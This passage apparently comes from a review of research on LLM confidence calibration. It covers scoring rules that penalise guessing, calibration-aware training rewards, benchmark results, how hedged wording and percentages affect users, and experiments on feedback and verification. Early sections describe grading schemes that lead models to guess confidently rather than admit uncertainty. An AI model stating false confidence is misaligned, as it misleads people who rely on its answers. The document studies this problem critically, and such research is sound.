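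Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation of models' mistakes with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a well-calibrated model at this stage will make some mistakes even if the training text has no errors. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

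Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than declining, and a company that trains its models to do well on such tests trains them to guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

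Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for declining, only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 1 point at t = 0.5, which is the rule Marcoccia and colleagues' participants faced when they could win or lose 10 cents.

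Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust to it. Without a stated threshold, a harsher penalty would favor more cautious models, and developers would have trouble agreeing which model was better. They also want the penalties added to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a few separate tests that penalize guessing would not outweigh all the others.

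This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of today's guessing comes from the way tests are graded. The remedy also depends on the model having a good estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model that assigns 98% confidence to every answer will answer every question under all three penalties, however often it is wrong.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to produce better estimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the squared error used in the Brier score:

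Reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer given at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

A model always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance, p, that it is right. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average. Giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence avoids any penalty but earns 0.

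The logarithmic rule, another common way to score probabilities, works differently because it penalises confident mistakes without limit. If Damani and colleagues had used it, a model with a 50% chance of being right could have earned at most about −0.19 on average. It would have earned more, a score of 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, covering subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics:

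| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained models on mathematics instead, the reward reduced the error on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10.

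After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Its accuracy was 63% and its calibration error was 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed to be 100% sure every time. On the other questions, this training made calibration worse than before, as Kalai and colleagues' argument would predict. With the new reward, the AUC was 0.69 on similar questions and 0.68 on the others.

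Calibration didn't transfer fully to unfamiliar kinds of question, where the new reward still left an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. A separate model trained only to judge the first one's answers was nearly as well calibrated on these questions, with an error of 0.24, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.58) and required running two models. Damani and colleagues' experiments don't show whether the method would help much larger models, which may already be better calibrated.

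### Calibration in 2026

The best models are now fairly well calibrated on examination questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions of the kind that Indian medical students face. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
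| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's and Claude's stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about six percentage points on average. Across all six models, the average gap ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 points for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so some of the spread is probably due to chance.

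Calibration is worse when questions are hard. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. In one set, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. They were 34.2% confident of being within one year, but the true chance was 9.6%. They were 80.5% confident of being within 20 years, and the true chance was 92.0%. Moore and Healy describe the same pattern in people.

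Models designed to reason at length before answering adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of these guesses much better than other models did. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true chance of a correct guess averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used 200 questions designed to tempt models into overconfidence, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book is. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of 15 models, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 that a model could expect by guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the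 newer models.

One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, nearly matching the best models. But the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.21 and Gemini 0.14. Varying confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score much more than Gemini's, although one person is not a representative sample.

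### Where stated confidence fails

Multiple-choice questions normally include the right answer, and models do worse when it is missing. On 500 unaltered medical questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found that GPT-5 averaged 81% confidence and answered 83% correctly. They then replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The share of questions it got wrong with high confidence rose from 3% to 19%.

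The wording may have misled the model, because the questions still contained all their original information and only the correct option had been removed. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used "None of the other answers is correct" as the replacement option and included a note in the prompt that one option was there for such cases. GPT-5.5 chose it in 88 of 100 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 82. These models were also newer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the clearer instructions.

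When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added a warning that clinical details might be incomplete, confidence hardly changed, which they also count as a failure. But the warning removed no details, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

A model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident on certain cases. The model tested in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was underconfident on most of its cases. But in one set of nine trials involving a patient with signs of both Alzheimer's disease and depression, it was 73% confident and right only four times.

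Models may be less well calibrated when they write explanations than when they choose an option. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explained radiology results to patients, and their stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of at most 0.12). Such failures may often go unnoticed, because only a minority of studies reported calibration, according to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field.

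Newer models still differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy when they have to find the answer in a set of documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 financial questions, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for a 90% confidence threshold that gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 9 for a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-5.6-sol would have answered every question and lost an average of about 0.7 points on each. When Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of 90% or more, it averaged 94.5% and was right 94.8% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on such answers fell to 88.9%, while its confidence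 hardly changed.

The automatic grader in this test marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. In the harder condition, the six models together had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of the answers marked wrong. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about half.

The most recent models also seldom decline to answer. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a 137-question test of Australian clinical policy, GPT-6 Astra declined 0.7% of the questions and got 7.3% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 declined none and got 16.1% wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, declined 20.4% and got 24.8% wrong, a lower error rate than ten models that answered more questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer mistakes than Haiku, but when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

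Models may have better information about their mistakes than their answers show. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of the problem is how models communicate uncertainty, and even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if users interpret it correctly.

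## How can a model convey its uncertainty to users?

A model may have a fairly good estimate of whether its answer is right, but users usually see only the text it writes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of that estimate reaches users by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The **calibration gap** is how much less closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy. The **discrimination gap** is how much worse people are at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. In a 2025 statement from UC Irvine, the researchers' university, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

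### How much reaches the user

In the researchers' first experiment, 122 Americans each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

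In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The last column of the table covers only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
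| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o, but only because the model's own confidence was also poorly calibrated, being too low rather than too high.

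The choice of questions may partly explain why people overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence would range evenly from low to high, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions affected GPT-3.5's accuracy less and PaLM 2's almost not at all. It also doesn't explain why people were so poor at spotting the wrong answers.

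Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. But participants saw all three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. Nobody in the experiment therefore used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, a little over half the improvement in the table. However, people who used a consistent chatbot for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more than these participants did.

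Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them find the mistakes. Across the three models, people's AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word replies such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal estimates justify. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may make explanations too convincing. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, and the words most likely to follow an answer usually support it.

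A model told to sound unsure may invent a reason for its doubt. When asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the same explanation ended with a different answer.

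### Why a warning may not improve decisions

Participants who saw the exam questions also answered them, giving the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on those questions. Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they rarely knew a better one.

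A warning that an answer may be wrong is more useful to someone who can check the answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 Americans made five choices using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5.

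The LLM users took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, and the search engine users took 3.4 minutes. On the first four choices, the LLM users were right 95% of the time and the search engine users 92%. The last choice included a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 47% of the LLM users were right, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

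Of the 51 LLM users, the 24 who got accurate figures all chose the right vehicle, and the 27 who got wrong figures all chose the wrong one. None of the 27 rephrased the question or checked any measurement afterwards. At the end, the LLM users rated their results about as reliable as the search engine users rated theirs. This suggests that the 27 hadn't noticed the error, though one mistake in five choices might not have changed their overall rating much even if they had.

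In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people an LLM tool and varied only the colour of the measurements in its replies. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the remaining measurements highlighted in green. On the choice where the tool was likely to make a mistake, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlights and 58% with both colours.

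Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people with highlighting who began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles in a single question, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult choice. Only 5 of 24 did on the previous choice, where the figures were usually right. The highlights therefore made people check more when there were errors to find, with little unnecessary checking otherwise.

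These were close to ideal conditions. The researchers had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice, so the red highlights mostly marked real mistakes, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. A chatbot that repeats its mistakes, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did in Kelly and colleagues' tests, would falsely reassure them instead. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of the people who had highlighting chose the wrong vehicle. The experiment also didn't measure how sure people were of their choices, only how reliable they found the tool.

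Whether a warning makes users more accurate depends on what they do after seeing it. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful, 10 of which are right. A user who ignores the marks gets 80 right. A user who replaces the marked answers with their own guesses, a third of which are right, gets about 77. A user who looks up the marked answers and finds the right one 90% of the time gets 88.

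If the chatbot marked all 100 answers instead, the user would have to look up five times as many and would have no reason to start with any particular one. People might well stop paying attention to such a warning, though the car experiments were too short to show whether they do. If the user ignored it, he would be back at 80.

### What people hear in an expression of doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of wording in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

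Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This isn't strong evidence that "I'm not sure" works better, since one effect can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is small. But other research also suggests that small changes in wording matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that followed each of many phrases, including these:

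| Wording | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The reported percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably got about 25 responses. One response more or less would change a figure by four points, so the small differences mean nothing. Still, few speakers would expect "pretty certain" to convince 80% of people and "pretty sure" only 52%.

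Hardly anyone relied on an answer worded like the one in the top row, presumably in part because of the "maybe". But "not 100% sure" is literally true of a model that gives its answer a 95% chance of being right. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that the phrases chat models most often use to express doubt include "I'm not sure", "not entirely sure", "not completely sure" and "not 100% sure". If a model used these phrases for every answer with a 70% chance of being right, many users would reject answers that are usually correct.

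People also respond differently to the same words. Nearly half of them didn't rely on an answer that began with "I'm pretty sure". Some may have thought the phrase meant a lower probability than others did, and some may have wanted more certainty before relying on any answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people agreed only moderately about which explanations deserved more confidence. The correlation between two people's ratings of the different wordings and lengths averaged 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for trivia.

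### What a percentage does

A percentage can easily mislead, even though it looks more precise than "pretty sure". In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage.

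Explanations didn't change people's confidence, which averaged 5.70 with an explanation of the verdict and 5.78 in each of the other groups. People were slightly more confident when the AI gave a certainty above 50%, averaging about 5.9, compared with 5.6 when it gave a lower one. But a person can be very confident that a claim needs more research, so this small drop doesn't show how much less people believed the AI's verdict.

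The effect on people's decisions was larger. They used 63% of the verdicts with high percentages and 47% of those with low ones. People apparently responded to the percentage even though it gave no information about which verdicts to trust, since Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts at each level were wrong. But there were only eight claims, so the evidence may have happened to be clearer for those with high percentages.

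One claim shown to participants was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false, with 31% certainty. The instructions described the percentage as the AI's confidence that its verdict was correct, so taken literally, 31% meant the verdict was probably wrong. But the verdict was right, according to the evidence that participants could open beside it. The researchers had calculated the AI's uncertainty from how widely the model spread its probability over three labels (true, false and not enough information), which is different from the chance that the verdict was right.

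The explanation of the AI's uncertainty about windmills was also confusing. One passage of evidence quoted the false claim to correct it, but the explanation presented the quoted words as support for the claim. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation may give users more confidence than the model's actual reasoning justifies.

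Participants could read the evidence behind every verdict, and nearly all opened at least some of it. Those who got no real explanation opened more. This may have made up for the missing explanation, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect confidence when people have no evidence to compare them with. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they distinguished between them fairly well.

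### When the AI's confidence becomes the user's own

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment, as Koch reported. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted other people's incomes, each making 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then another 40 alone. People's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the AI's stated confidence while they worked with it, and stayed closer to that level when they worked alone again. Telling people immediately whether each prediction was right reduced the shift but, according to Koch, did not eliminate it.

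The AI acted as an adviser for some participants, an equal partner for others, and a decision-maker under human supervision for the rest. No group made all 120 predictions alone, so practice may have contributed to the changes. Li and colleagues suggest that people imitated the AI, since earlier experiments found that people who make decisions together also become more alike in how confident they are.

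Even an accurate percentage can cause overconfidence. Suppose a woman is right 60% of the time and is 60% sure of her answers. She works with an AI that is right 85% of the time and says so, and her confidence in her own judgment rises to 75%. If she has learned nothing from the AI, she will be 15 points overconfident when she next works alone. A similar shift toward the AI's confidence could reduce overconfidence in someone equally accurate who began 95% sure. To prevent this shift, a chatbot would have to make clear that the percentage applies only to its own answer, not to the user's judgment, though Li and colleagues' results don't show whether users would make that distinction.

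### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

If the same phrase means different things to different people, a developer can't decide by looking at the text alone whether "probably" was the right word. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes to judge wording by what readers conclude from it. A model writes a passage, z. A reader then uses the passage to answer a related question, x, by giving each possible answer a probability. We can treat the reader as a function, f, that turns the question and the passage into a forecast:

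Forecast = f(x, z)

A model conveys its uncertainty well to a reader if the forecasts he makes after reading its answers are calibrated. For example, a man might read a model's description of a drug and think there is a 70% chance that the drug interacts with alcohol. He may be wrong about this drug, but across many such passages and questions, 70% of his 70% forecasts should be correct.

To train a model this way, a developer scores each reader's forecast with a rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score, and rewards the model for passages that lead to good scores. If readers take "probably" to mean 60%, the model earns the most reward by using the word only for statements with about a 60% chance of being true. Damani and colleagues instead scored the percentage the model stated, regardless of how a reader would interpret it. The reader-based approach also suits long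 replies better, because a single percentage can't describe a page with one doubtful claim among twenty solid ones.

Calibration alone would be too easy a target, since a reader who learns nothing from a passage can still be calibrated by always forecasting the average. The scoring rule also rewards discrimination, which encourages the model to be as informative as it can while leaving readers uncertain where it is uncertain.

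A weakness of the definition is that it applies to a particular kind of reader. If a passage suits someone who takes "probably" to mean 60%, someone who takes it to mean 80% will be overconfident. Training also requires a great many forecasts, so a developer may be tempted to use another LLM as the reader. The resulting wording might suit the LLM better than it suits people. Bean and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced their human participants with simulated patients, who used the chatbots' advice much more successfully.

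Later work uses surveys of how people understand such phrases. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes a method with three steps:

1. The researchers estimate a model's confidence in each of its answers with the kind of true-or-false question that Kadavath and colleagues used.
2. They convert each estimate into a phrase, using a survey in which people matched phrases to ranges of probability.
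3. They train the model on answers that contain the matching phrases.

After this training, the models' phrases were well calibrated against the survey's ranges. This method is easier than collecting forecasts from readers, but it relies on how an average reader interprets each phrase in isolation, and people may interpret the same phrase differently within medical advice.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a way to test models on more varied wording. The researchers had an LLM write 50 sentences for each question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to answer. People then annotated the sentences, and the researchers used the dataset to compare how several models express confidence. Such a test can show whether a model's wording matches its accuracy, but not whether users make better decisions as a result. In the study by Steyvers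 and colleagues, participants became better calibrated, but their answers did not improve.

### Choosing between the options

A health chatbot could also list several possible diagnoses or decline to answer. Each option gives the user different information:

| Option | What the user learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The answer may be wrong | People take the same phrase differently |
| A percentage | How likely the answer is to be right | People act on it even if it is badly calibrated |
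| Highlighting | Which part to check | Checking may turn up the same mistake |
| Possible diagnoses | What else it could be | People may not know how to choose |
| Declining | They need another source | They lose some correct answers |

Spatharioti and colleagues suggest testing highlighting against hedged wording, percentages and links to sources, because they can't tell from their experiment which works best. How well highlighting works also depends on what it marks. They cite a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues of programmers using AI-written code, in which highlighting the parts people were likely to edit helped more than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability. A model may give a word a low probability only because there are many other ways of saying the same thing.

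A list of diagnoses accurately reflects what a chatbot can't determine from a short description, but the user still has to pick the right one, which Bean and colleagues' participants did barely better than chance. A list is likely to help more if the chatbot also gives one piece of advice that is sensible whichever diagnosis is right.

Declining to answer is the clearest way to express doubt, but a chatbot that declines often enough to avoid most of its mistakes will also withhold many good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites an average AUC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. That is well above chance but too low to avoid most mistakes without losing many good answers. When a user asks about symptoms, declining usually means telling them to see a doctor.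 The symptom checker iTriage is an extreme example, since it sent everyone to the emergency department.

### One triage message, written three ways

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that one of her calves has been painful and swollen since a long flight. The model estimates an 85% chance that she has strained a muscle and a 15% chance that she has a blood clot, which could travel to her lungs. (These figures are invented.) An overconfident chatbot might reply: "You have strained a muscle. Rest your leg for a few days." Here are three ways to add the missing uncertainty:

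| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Words | "I'm not sure, but I think you have strained a muscle. Rest your leg for a few days." |
| Percentage | "There is an 85% chance that you have strained a muscle. Rest your leg for a few days." |
| Possible diagnoses | "This could be a strained muscle or a blood clot, and I can't tell which. See a doctor today. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance now." |

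Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the first version would make her less likely to accept the diagnosis. But that version doesn't mention a clot, so she wouldn't know what to fear or how soon to act. She might search further, or she might decide that a few days' rest can't hurt.

The percentage may be perfectly calibrated and still lead her to the wrong decision. It tells her how likely the strain is, while what she needs to know is whether it is safe to wait. That depends on how bad it would be to wait with a clot:

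See a doctor if: chance of a clot × harm of waiting with a clot > cost of the visit

If waiting with a clot is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, she should go whenever the chance of a clot is above 2%. At 15% she should clearly go, but an 85% chance of a strained muscle sounds like a reason to stay at home. Highlighting "strained a muscle" in red would have a similar weakness, because it would show her which words to doubt but not that the alternative is a clot.

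The third version expresses the most doubt about the diagnosis and the least about what to do. The user can rightly be sure that she should see a doctor today even if she is quite unsure what is wrong with her leg. If the model's estimate is correct, 85 of every 100 women who get this message will not have a clot, and some of them will have worried for nothing. A chatbot that mentioned blood clots to everyone with a sore leg would cause much more needless worry, and users might start to ignore it.

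A trial of these messages would have to record whether people went to the doctor, and how sure they were of their diagnosis and their decision. Better wording also can't correct a bad estimate. If the model had put the chance of a clot at 1% when it was really 15%, following the same rule would have meant staying at home, however carefully the chatbot phrased its advice to her.

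## Do feedback and second sources correct users' confidence?

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, something else has to correct the user's confidence. She might learn later that the answer was wrong, check it against a second source, or think the question through before reading the reply. A good correction, like a good explanation, should make her doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

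### Four experiments on an adviser's record

Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with payment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser.

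The adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers chose. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer either always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while another 128 students in Experiment 2 got no feedback. The table covers the fifth conversation. "Persuaded" means the student ended up choosing the adviser's answer, and the shift is the change in confidence towards that answer, in points.

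| Adviser's earlier record | Persuaded, feedback | Shift, feedback | Persuaded, no feedback | Shift, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 48 | 90% | 46 |
| Right half the time | 80% | 30 | 88% | 43 |
| Always wrong | 61% | 19 | 89% | 45 |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, its influence, measured by students' confidence, fell by more than half, but 61% of students still took its answer on the fifth question. That figure overstates the adviser's influence, because each student had been very unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

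Students became much too sure of the fifth question, even with feedback on the earlier ones. Their average rating rose from 21 to 76, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If 0 means a guess between two options, as the researchers' calculations assume, students went from about 60% sure to 88% sure. Some of that rise may have come from choosing questions with unusually low ratings, which would tend to go up on a second try anyway. But this probably doesn't explain all of it, because ratings across all the questions averaged only about 65.

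Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last question was a harder test of the adviser's influence, because each student returned to the question they had been most confidently right about. Some students had a conversation in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a one-line hint naming that answer.

| Persuaded to give up a right answer | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
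|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record but made them more likely to accept the first mistake of an adviser with a good one. Averaged over the two records, conversations persuaded about 44% of students with feedback and 43% without it. Students had learned whom to trust, but not how to recognise a bad argument. This would usually serve them well outside an experiment, because an adviser that has always been right is seldom wrong the next time.

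When an AI that has been reliable suddenly starts giving wrong answers, users can miss the change if nobody points it out. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI's help, and in the last round the researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with a deceptive one. When people answered without having watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to about 20%, but their confidence did not fall.

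Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to distinguish. In the first conversation, before it had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, so people seem to start with high trust in an LLM and lose it when they learn of mistakes. The human advisers were at a disadvantage, though, because they wrote much shorter messages and often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Even when that answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

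### Why feedback is rare

Jones and colleagues point out that most everyday questions never get such prompt and clear feedback. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A rejected job application doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice on the cover letter was bad, since many other things affect the outcome. Disputes about history or a friend's motives may never be settled. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake.

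The experiments support that last point. Across all four, an LLM arguing for the truth was about 17 points more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood when participants had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point more when they had been 50% confident. Confident people could resist some false arguments, but their confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

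Noticing mistakes didn't always change whose advice students followed. In Experiment 2, students who got no feedback correctly rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally often.

Participants had five short conversations in one sitting with an LLM instructed to mislead them, so people who use a chatbot for months may learn more about its weaknesses. Participants also weren't paid for correct answers. Payment might have improved their accuracy more than it lowered their confidence, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that it made AI users more accurate but barely less confident.

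### Do people check the right answers?

A user who gets no feedback can look for a second source. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, click a web search button or use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

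Participants could check everything, but their odds of answering correctly were still almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Many seemed to follow a fixed habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions.

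Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Trust is clearly linked to checking, though the direction of the link is unclear because someone who checked the answers and found mistakes may have reported less trust as a result.

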